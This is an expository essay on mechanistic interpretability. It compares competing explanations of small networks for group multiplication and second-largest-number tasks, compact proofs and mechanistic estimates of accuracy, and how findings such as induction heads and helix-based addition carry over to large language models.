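In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) described a different algorithm in the same kind of network. Cosets are sets of reorderings, such as the 24 that send item 2 to position 4. In their account, each hidden unit is tied to one coset. If the result belongs to that coset, the contributions of the two inputs cancel and the unit stays near zero. Otherwise, the unit raises the scores of the answers outside the coset. Together, many units make the right answer score highest.

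An idealized case shows how both accounts can fit. Suppose the right answer is the arrangement 24153. With the 4-by-4 tables, an answer's score is the number of positions where it agrees with the right one, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and 42153, which agrees in three positions, scores 2. Now suppose the network uses cosets instead, with one equally strong unit for each of the 25 pairings of an item with a position. The right answer lies outside 20 of the 25 cosets, so it scores 20. The arrangement 42153 lies outside 18 of those 20, so it scores 18. The two methods' scores differ by exactly 16 for every possible answer. They therefore always make the same choice by the same margin, and nobody could tell from the network's answers which method it uses.

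Both groups also examined the networks' internals. In the main network of *A Toy Model of Universality*, the one-number representation and a 4-by-4 one accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the 4-by-4 product from the hidden units raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 a network would get by treating all 120 answers as equally likely. Stander and colleagues ran their own interventions and concluded that their account was faithful.

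### What a proof added

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to use explanations to prove that a network is accurate. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest in the idealized network. It then works out how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must be right on that pair.

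Trying all 14,400 pairs gives the network's exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation should guarantee a high accuracy with less computation. This test helped to compare the accounts. The next section discusses how far it measures understanding.

The program based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of 0% on each of 100 trained networks. One reason is that the coset account allows many different weights that would make the two contributions cancel in the right cases, and some of these would also make a unit stay near zero when it shouldn't. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from representations either. Chughtai and his colleagues had not explained how ReLU units multiply two tables, which is also the weakest part of the evidence on modular addition.

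Wu and colleagues then found structure that both earlier groups had missed. The networks use a small set of points, such as the five corners of the four-dimensional solid, and each reordering moves these points into one another's places. For the five corners, a complete circuit has at least one hidden unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs, and the unit's value depends on where the two reorderings move the corners in its pair. Using this account, the program guaranteed an accuracy close to 100% for about half of the networks, in roughly a third of the time it takes to try every pair of reorderings. It guaranteed nothing for the rest, and the researchers found that many of those had weights that did not fit their account.

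The corners also explain what the earlier groups saw. Reorderings move the corners according to the 4-by-4 tables, so the tables appear in the weights. All the reorderings that send a given corner to the same place form a coset, and they have the same effect on a unit. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input weights follow the corner pattern if and only if they have both of the properties the earlier groups had found. Each earlier explanation was an incomplete description of the same networks, although the two had seemed to conflict.

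The new account also explains a result it was not designed to explain. *A Toy Model of Universality* had reported that networks learn one 4-by-4 representation much more often than another of the same size. According to the new account, the common one needs five corners and 25 hidden units, while the rarer one needs ten points and 100 units. This is good evidence for the corners, because there would be no reason to expect an account that merely fitted the weights to get the frequencies right.

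The third premise of the argument was true but did not apply to this dispute, because the explanations were compatible. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before, so passing those interventions was weak evidence for the account. A failed proof is also weak evidence against an explanation, since the cosets were present in the original network but the proof based on them guaranteed only 0% accuracy.

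McCracken, Wei and colleagues have since found exact and approximate cosets in networks trained to combine rotations and flips of a polygon (*The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*). This task lies between modular addition and reordering, so the finding supports the earlier conjecture that such cosets appear throughout this family of tasks.

### A labelling function nobody recovered

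Researchers who study modular addition know what the network is supposed to compute. In February 2023, Stephen Casper made the problem harder by training two networks on labels from secret functions and challenging others to recover the functions and explain the networks. Casper reports in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that solvers found the function for one network, a classifier of handwritten digits. He counted the challenge for the other, a one-layer transformer, as solved only with reservations, because the solvers explained the network without finding the function that produced its labels.

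The transformer took two numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. It was right on 98.6% of the 12,769 pairs, about half of which it had trained on. When the pairs are plotted as dots in a square, the correct labels form regions with curved edges. The solvers argued that the network had memorized the rough shapes of these regions rather than learned a formula for them. In their account, it compares each pair with two stored patterns and answers 1 if both comparisons pass a threshold. They tested this by replacing internal values with those from other pairs wherever their account implied that the answer should stay the same. The network was still right about 94% of the time.

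If they are correct, nobody could have read Casper's function from the weights, because the weights did not contain it. Many functions would produce nearly the same regions, and a network that stores approximate shapes gives no reason to prefer one of them. An explanation can therefore show how a network works without identifying the rule that generated the data.

Another researcher later gave a different account of the same transformer. In each row of the square, the labels are either all the same or change once or twice. The researcher found hidden units that push a whole row, or just its left or right part, towards one answer. Four of the 1,024 hidden units were enough to reproduce 98.7% of the network's answers. In this account, the network does follow a coherent algorithm, and only the places where the label changes are approximate.

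The two accounts may be compatible, because one mainly describes the values that reach the hidden units and the other describes what those units do with them. Much of the disagreement is about whether a few simple rules with memorized cut-off points should count as an algorithm.

### Narrowing the choice, or accepting several

One response is to adopt stricter standards, such as preferring the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected just because it involves one more unit.

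Finding the smallest set of components that is enough for a task can sometimes settle where a computation happens. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested five language models that differ only in their seed on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. In each model, exactly one pair of its 144 attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) was enough for the task, and no single head was. But this result depends on how well a set has to do to count as enough. The smallest set can also change during training while the model's accuracy stays the same.

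A stricter standard would require an explanation to account for what it leaves out. A circuit would then fail as an explanation if it left out another working circuit in the network. Méloux and colleagues recommend moving toward such a standard. It would solve the problem of redundant circuits, though perhaps not that of the two formulas for XOR.

Researchers can also test an explanation on new cases. This test exposed the maps that had memorized names. In *capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Acelas automatically scores solvers' answers against a test set they have not seen. But new inputs can't separate explanations that predict the same outputs for every input. Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) is a puzzle about two transformers that always find the largest number in a list. Every correct method gives the same answers, so solvers had to support their proposed algorithms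 with evidence from inside the networks. In such cases, new interventions are more useful than new inputs, as with the single swap that decided between the two readings of p and q.

Researchers can also accept several explanations and choose between them by purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities and make the same predictions. They also describe a dispute about a method for finding maps with gradient descent. Critics objected that it could activate pathways that a network doesn't normally use. Its defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network.

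It is reasonable to accept several explanations as long as they agree on what the user needs to know. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's output can read p as either OR or AND. But if they plan to change p, they have to read it as OR, because reading it as AND would lead them to predict the wrong result.

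## When an explanation is complete

An explanation can be correct and still leave a lot out. Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, and Huang and colleagues accepted a program if it matched a network on 90% of test inputs. Such cut-offs are partly a matter of judgement. Two groups of researchers have proposed stricter standards, under which someone must be able to work out the network's accuracy from the explanation, without measuring it. This tests whether the explanation covers everything that matters.

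### Short proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed that a good explanation should lead to a short proof that guarantees high accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied this test to networks for reorderings. Gross and colleagues tried it on transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had a single attention step and about 8,300 parameters. The researchers trained 151 of these transformers from different seeds, and the transformers' average accuracy was 99.92% over all possible sequences.

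The networks all work in much the same way. A number's share of attention depends almost entirely on its size, and each number gets about 3.4 times as much as the next number down. The network then copies the numbers it attends to, raising each one's logit roughly in proportion to its share. If the sequence is 7, 3, 9, 8, the 9 gets about 73% of the attention, the 8 gets 21%, the 7 gets 6% and the 3 gets almost none, so the network picks 9. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but few sequences contain only such numbers.

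This account is easy to follow, but it doesn't establish how often the network is right. To turn it into a proof, Gross and colleagues needed a calculation that produces a number from the weights, and an argument that this number can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They measured the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof checks the network on all 16,777,216 sequences and uses no explanation of how it works. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For each sequence, it checks simpler ones that keep the largest and last numbers and use at most one other number from the original. For 7, 3, 9, 8, these include 7, 7, 9, 8 and 3, 3, 9, 8. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this kind is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. The shortest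 proofs also use the finding that attention depends on the size of the numbers. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and use the worst case for the whole group.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

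The guarantees fall because a proof must use the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate. Suppose one part of a network adds y to the right answer's lead and another adds 10 − y, where y is between 0 and 10. Together they always add 10, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately guarantees only 0. The trick in the table moves most of what the two parts share into one of them before taking the worst cases. It doubled the guarantee without making the proof noticeably longer.

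Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour. The count was about a billion for the longest proof and between 4,000 and 16,000 for the others. Among short proofs of the same type, the guarantee was usually higher for networks in which attention depended more purely on size. So explanations that are more faithful to the network do better by this standard, as they should.

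A compact proof can also give a low guarantee for a good explanation. In the weights that determine attention, the effect of size was about 600 times stronger than the next strongest pattern. But when the researchers simplified each of the underlying weight tables separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless. They called this problem compounding structureless errors. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. A high guarantee from a short proof is strong evidence of both, but a low guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, as the coset account of reorderings showed.

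### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center funded this work but doesn't expect proofs to succeed on large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of a network, and that it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0. People expect this because they know of no pattern that would make 0 more or less common than other digits.

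A heuristic explanation uses this kind of reasoning. We assume that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and make a best guess on that basis. If someone later finds a connection, we revise the guess.

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the idea to a transformer that picks the largest of ten numbers. He followed the network's calculation step by step, tracking the distribution of each quantity over all inputs instead of its value for one input. He summarized each distribution by ten averages, one for each tenth of its values, and usually treated two quantities as independent when working out how they were related would have taken too much computation. He estimated that the network put an average probability of 99.992% on the right answer, and the true figure was 99.990%.

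The close match is weak evidence for the explanation, since almost any account of why this network works would predict a figure near 100%. Wu ran a harder test by adding random noise to the weights, which made the network less accurate by varying amounts. His estimates were then about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. A guaranteed minimum from a proof is never above the true accuracy, but the Alignment Research Center accepts the risk of being wrong in return for estimates that are usually much closer than the guarantees.

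The Alignment Research Center now uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights. Sampling, by contrast, means running the network on random inputs and assuming that they are typical. The center says that explaining a trained network amounts to giving a mechanistic estimate of its loss, or in practice its accuracy. Some estimates are very poor. If a network chooses between ten positions, someone who hasn't looked at its weights could estimate its accuracy at 10%. Researchers therefore need a way to grade estimates, and the center uses two.

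The first compares a mechanistic estimate with sampling. If a network's true accuracy is p and someone tests it on N random inputs, then

expected squared error = p × (1 − p) / N

If a network's accuracy is 95.3%, an estimate from 100 random inputs is typically off by about 2 percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 is off by about 0.2. A mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as close for the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so researchers average the error over networks from different seeds, or over noisy copies of one network.

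### Counting coincidences

The second way of grading an estimate is surprise accounting, which measures, in bits, how much remains coincidental after an explanation. An event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, one with a probability of one quarter carries two, and so on.

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the things that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the network's success would still seem to someone who knew the explanation.

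The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs, each true or false. The top and bottom halves of the circuit receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for all 256 combinations of inputs. Each explanation in the table adds one observation to the explanation above it.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
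|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR, so it is true three quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last observation completes the explanation because it means the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them must be true. The pattern of NOT gates in the third row hardly lowers the total by itself, but the final explanation needs it. Someone who kept only the observations that lowered the total immediately might have dropped it.

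Researchers decide when to stop looking by comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, takes ten bits of optimization. If the total surprise is no higher than the optimization, the Alignment Research Center counts the explanation as a full understanding, because training accounts for whatever coincidences remain. By this standard, even a lookup table is a good and complete explanation if the network has only memorized its answers and no other explanation has a lower total.

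### Ten weights and forty bits

AlgZoo's networks for finding the second-largest number illustrate both tests. The smallest one reads two numbers. The hand-set version from earlier sections has hidden units h and k and always answers correctly. When it reads 3 and then 1, its state (h, k) goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (0, 2). The logits are −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so it picks the 1.

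The trained version gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong when the numbers come from a standard bell curve. To explain its accuracy, the Alignment Research Center first rescaled its two units, which doesn't change any of its answers. The update rules for an item x are then

new h = ReLU(x − a × h + b × k)
new k = ReLU(−x + c × h − d × k)

Here a and d are between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. In the hand-set network, all four equal 1. After the last item, the second logit minus the first is q × k − p × h, where p and q are positive. The network picks the second position when this difference is positive.

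Suppose the first number, x, is positive. The state after one step is (x, 0). When the second number, y, arrives, h becomes ReLU(y − ax) and k becomes ReLU(cx − y). What happens next depends on the size of y:

- If y is below ax, only k is active. The difference is q(cx − y), which is positive, so the network picks the second number. This is right, because y is smaller than x.
- If y is above cx, only h is active. The difference is −p(y − ax), which is negative, so the network picks the first number. This is right too.
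- If y is between ax and cx, both units are active, and the difference is (pa + qc)x − (p + q)y.

The network can make errors only in the last region, which contains the pairs whose two numbers are nearly equal. It gets all of these pairs right only if pa + qc equals p + q. In the trained network, the two sums agree to within about one part in 2,048. Three similar regions cover negative x, and again errors can occur only in the middle one.

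The error rate follows from geometry. If every pair is a point on a plane, with x across and y up, the right answer changes along the diagonal line x = y. The network's answer changes along a line that is very slightly tilted. The bell curve makes all directions from the centre equally likely, so the share of wrong answers is the angle between the lines, added up over both middle regions, divided by a full turn. This comes to

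1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

which closely matches the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to get as close, so the estimate easily passes the first test.

For surprise accounting, the explanation depends on the following checks:

- the signs of all ten weights, and whether a, b, c and d are above or below 1 (14 bits);
- which of the two numbers has the larger coefficient in each of the four outer regions (4 bits);
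- the near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each (22 bits).

The total is 40 bits. This may be slightly too high, because the four checks in the second item follow from the first. In the region where y is below ax, for instance, the coefficients are qc and q, so which is larger depends only on whether c is above 1. A tidier version of the same explanation would need 36 bits. The total therefore depends on how the explanation is written, and someone may always find a shorter version.

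The Alignment Research Center thinks 40 bits is plausibly about as much optimization as training supplied, since training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal, so it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. But it didn't measure that amount, so the verdict depends partly on judgement, even for a network with ten weights.

### Using symmetry

The next network has four hidden units and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Its behaviour also divides into regions in which the logits are weighted sums of the inputs, but there are many more regions, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For a long enough sequence, checking each region would involve more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights, and the amount of optimization can't exceed the number of bits in the weights.

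The researchers reduced the work by exploiting approximate symmetries. The hand-set network with ten weights has an exact symmetry. If both inputs change sign, h and k swap values, and so do the logits. Checking the three regions where x is positive therefore also covers the other three. A trained network's symmetries are usually only approximate, because its weights don't match perfectly. An explanation that uses one avoids many checks, but it has to account for the mismatch.

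For the network with 32 parameters, the Alignment Research Center produced two estimates that rely on different symmetries, take different amounts of computation, and roughly match the results of sampling. The center believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but says this is less clear than for the smaller one. The researchers also used their analysis to set weights by hand for the same task, reaching 99.99% accuracy.

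### Where the explanation runs out

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Each unit can be on or off at each of the ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 combinations, although many may never occur. Nobody can check these one by one, so the researchers looked for hidden units whose values they could describe.

They started with two units, numbers 2 and 4, that receive almost nothing from the others. Call their values u and v. To a good approximation, when an item x arrives,

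new u = ReLU(u + v)
new v = ReLU(x − u − v)

Let M stand for u + v, which starts at 0 and is never negative. The new u is M, and the new v is the amount by which x exceeds M, or 0 if x is smaller. Their sum is therefore x or M, whichever is larger. So u + v always equals the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative, and u equals the same maximum without the latest number. If the numbers are 2, 5 and 3, the pair (u, v) goes from (0, 2) to (2, 3) to (5, 0).

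Two more units build on this pair, using its values from the step before:

new unit 6 = ReLU(u − x)
new unit 7 = ReLU(u + v − x)

Unit 7 measures how far the latest number is below the largest so far. Unit 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the previous number. When the 3 arrives in the example, u is 2 and v is 3. Unit 7 becomes 2, because 3 is two less than 5. Unit 6 becomes 0, because 3 is the largest once the 5 is left out. Unit 1 combines all four of these units to leave out the number two places back.

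Maximums that each leave out one number are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. The researchers extended the pattern by hand to a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten of these maximums, each leaving out a different number. The network is 99% accurate, and its remaining errors may come mostly from the way these units treat negative numbers as 0. If fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, the maximums can't show which negative number is second-largest. This happens in about 1.1% of sequences (11 in 1,024).

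The researchers know a good method for the task and have found parts of it in the trained network. They still don't count this as an explanation of the network's accuracy, because they can't yet work out the 95.3% from what they know. They have described five of its 16 units, but most of the other 11 have many strong connections and are harder to separate. The hand-set network has more units than the trained one, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained units to it. They also ignored small errors in their approximations, and these errors grow as the researchers move on to more complicated units.

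That figure also reflects the network's mistakes. A perfect description of how to find the second-largest number would predict 100% accuracy and leave the 4.7% of wrong answers unexplained. The Alignment Research Center has asked other researchers to design a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation, which it says would be a major research breakthrough.

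### Readers' attempts

Several readers of the announcement tried to explain the network. One studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that each combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, in proportions that change with the time since the largest arrived. This description accounted for 99.2% of the variance in the units' values, though only about 95% for some subsets of the data. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern and hadn't looked at most of the other units.

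Another reader, Martin Keane, set every input except the two largest to zero. The network then got every sequence right, which made it easier to study. He found that its hidden state moves along a spiral as the sequence goes on, so its angle shows how long ago a number arrived. The output weights turn this angle into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest, and pushes the answer towards the right one of the two.

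Jacob Hilton, the Alignment Research Center's vice-president of research, asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. Keane would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them as the network ran, but Hilton thought Keane was getting close. Keane then worked out which units are active at each step. Once the active units are fixed, ReLU has no further effect, so he could combine all the steps into a single weighted sum.

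In Keane's simplification, the eight smaller numbers are zero and the network makes no mistakes, so its errors must come from the way those numbers interfere with the two largest. An account of the two largest numbers can show how the network succeeds, but deriving its 95.3% accuracy also requires explaining the interference.

### The matching sampling principle

These failures matter more if every network has a good mechanistic estimate, as the Alignment Research Center conjectures. Its 2025 essay *Competing with sampling* calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that there is always a mechanistic method that does at least as well as sampling, provided the method receives a suitable explanation of the network that isn't much longer than the list of weights. With as much computation as it takes to run the network on N inputs, the method's squared error should be no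 larger than that expected from N random samples.

The first version of the principle had a loophole, since the "explanation" could just state the answer. The researchers closed it by giving the network an extra input, which they call the context, and asking for the network's average output in a randomly chosen context, so that no short explanation could list the answers for every context.

The principle still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although the researchers give examples of what they mean. Suppose a method starts with an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, because it has no information that suggests otherwise. It then runs the network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Someone who relies on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic method should answer 100/2^n, which is almost 0 if n is large, because the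 100 runs reveal nothing about the network's structure that applies to the other inputs, so the estimate for those stays at 0. It can answer 1 only after it receives an explanation of why the output is always 1.

This makes the principle a bold claim. It implies, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies. In support, the researchers argue that if a network's average output differs from the default guess by too much to be chance, some structure must be responsible, and an explanation can describe it.

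They want such methods because sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding it by sampling would take about 10^18 inputs, which is too many for anyone to test. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results.

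### Networks with random weights

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center reported that, for one large class of networks, it had estimated the average value of each output more efficiently than sampling does. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary layered networks that are untrained, with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve.

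Suppose, for example, that a unit has weights 3 and 4 on two independent inputs, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its weighted sum then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the sum follows a bell curve, its average after ReLU is about 0.4 times its standard deviation, so we can calculate that the unit's average output is about 2 without running it on any inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues carried distributions through whole networks in this way. After the first layer the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the researchers also tracked corrections for the difference.

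They proved that if the number of layers is fixed and the desired error is small enough, the time their best method needs grows more slowly than sampling's by a factor of n, where n is the number of units per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of their experiments used ReLU. With 256 units per layer, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method is often slower than sampling in actual running time because the researchers haven't optimized their code.

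The result doesn't extend directly to AlgZoo. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve. In a trained network, certain more complicated departures can matter a great deal, so the method would need advice about which ones to track. The researchers hope to build this advice during training, updating it each time the weights change, but they expect that to be much harder.

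The network with 432 parameters also has only 16 hidden units. The theory applies to very wide layers, and the researchers don't know whether they can match sampling at high precision for narrow random networks. The 432-parameter network also applies the same weights ten times in a row, and the method gets worse with depth. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve on its methods for random networks. In the announcement, it still described good methods for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

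### Whether understanding has to produce a number

The partial account of the 432-parameter network shows why it is useful to ask for a numerical estimate. The account describes real hidden units and led to a hand-set network that works better than the original, so it could easily pass for an explanation, but asking for an estimate showed how much was missing.

The demand matters less when an explanation is exact. Once a person sees that the hand-set network with ten weights subtracts one number from the other, they know it is always right without counting regions or bits. Most trained networks follow a method only approximately, so a person can't tell from the method alone how much the deviations matter.

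An accuracy figure also doesn't show what each part of a network does, which someone who wants to change the network needs to know. Two conflicting accounts of the parts can imply the same accuracy, as the two readings of the XOR network do. The Alignment Research Center's fix for the loophole in its principle suggests a better version of the standard, in which an explanation should support good estimates of many quantities, including ones that nobody had in mind when they wrote it. These could include the effect of changing a hidden value.

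Someone can also produce a good estimate without understanding much. For an event with a probability of one in a million, always answering "zero" gives a smaller expected squared error than estimating from 100,000 samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore judged their estimates of rare events by relative error, which is 100% for anyone who answers zero. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. This is an achievement, but the networks had random weights and hadn't learned a task, so it doesn't explain how a network does one.

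The Alignment Research Center expects that people will not be able to understand the explanations of trained networks. Its researchers write that an explanation could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would read the explanation and use it to estimate the network's accuracy. Surprise accounting doesn't require a human reader either, since it counts coincidences and doesn't measure how easily someone can follow the argument. If Strevens is right about understanding, a person who received such an estimate would learn how accurate the network is, and perhaps that a good explanation exists, but not why the network works.

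A summary of Hilton's October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their answers. In the AlgZoo announcement a few months later, the Alignment Research Center describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The second description seems more accurate. An algorithm that reliably estimates how often a network will fail would be valuable even if nobody could understand how it reached its estimates. But the network's designers would still be unable to say why it works without a further explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

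## Whether small cases inform the study of large models

Hardly anyone needs a network that adds modulo 113 or finds the second-largest of ten numbers. Researchers study such networks mostly because they hope to learn something about the large models that people use. This hope can rest on any of three claims:

- Mechanisms carry over: large models do a task in the same way as small networks that learned it.
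- Methods carry over: a technique that researchers developed on small networks also helps them explain large ones.
- Failure carries over: if researchers can't fully explain a small network, they can't fully explain a large one either.

Each claim could be true without the others. For example, Fourier analysis could help researchers explain a language model that uses waves quite differently from Nanda and colleagues' network.

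### Induction heads

Small and large transformers consist of the same kinds of parts, and gradient descent trains both. If training produces a mechanism in a small network because it lowers the loss, it should produce that mechanism in a large one too. This is the universality hypothesis, applied to networks of different sizes. But a large network has room for mechanisms that don't fit into a small one, and training may produce those instead.

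The best-known test case is a mechanism that researchers first found in two-layer transformers with only attention layers. It works like Huang and colleagues' program for copying strings. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an attention head in the second layer, called an induction head, finds the word that followed the first "Ada" and predicts that it will come next.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads play a major role in how large models learn from their prompts without any change to their weights. They couldn't repeat their analysis of the weights, which is much more complicated in large models. They defined an induction head by its copying behaviour instead, and tried to show that such heads also do more general work and match the mechanism in the small networks. A survey, *Towards Uncovering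 How Large Language Model Works* (2024), noted that the theory still needed more ablation studies and that it left out the layers that process each position separately.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran such ablations on 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task shared by the examples in a prompt. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", an induction head has no earlier "big" to match, but a head that represents "give the opposite" could help the model answer "small".

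To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer show what the task is. If this made the model more likely to give the right answer, the head carried information about the task.

Induction heads and function vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both kinds, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But heads that ranked at the top for one kind usually scored fairly high for the other, so earlier researchers who removed induction heads had probably also removed some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function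 vector heads while sparing induction heads still made the models much less accurate. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

The studies also measured different things. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text (a token is a word or part of one), while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy after ten worked examples. By the older measure, induction heads did matter more in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

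Induction heads and function vector heads may still be related. In the models for which Yin and Steinhardt had snapshots from training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a network learn the more complex one. However, some function vector heads never behaved like induction heads, and the suggestion needs to be tested by removing induction heads during training.

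The mechanism from two-layer networks also exists in large models, but it contributes less to their learning from examples than researchers had thought. Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence against strong versions of universality. The finding is still consistent with a weaker version, in which networks of different sizes share some mechanisms but rely on them to different degrees.

### Addition with a helix

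Addition allows a closer comparison, because researchers know a lot about how small networks do it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

A Fourier transform of GPT-J's hidden values showed strong waves, as in the small networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each number a by the following quantities, mixed together by fitted weights:

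a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With only one value of T, increasing a number moves it around a circle and along a line at the same time, tracing a helix. On the circle with T = 10, 36 lies six tenths of the way round, and adding 59 turns it by another nine tenths. The total is one and a half turns, which is where numbers ending in 5 lie. On the circle with T = 100, the same procedure ends 95 hundredths of the way round.

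To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced its hidden values for the first number with those from another sum. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting the values that the helix predicts raised it by 7.21, while inserting those from a polynomial fit raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. This control matters because a flexible enough map can make almost any account fit, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

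In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' positions to the end of the prompt. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 produce the position of the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock, but say it may be only one of several methods. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two positions, where Nanda and colleagues' evidence was also weakest. The helix did not capture some of the structure in other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

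### Addition with many rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argued that these models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, each of which slightly raises the logits of certain answers, rather than by using a single algorithm. For example, one hidden unit in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore raises the logit of 158, as do other units that respond to different patterns in the problem.

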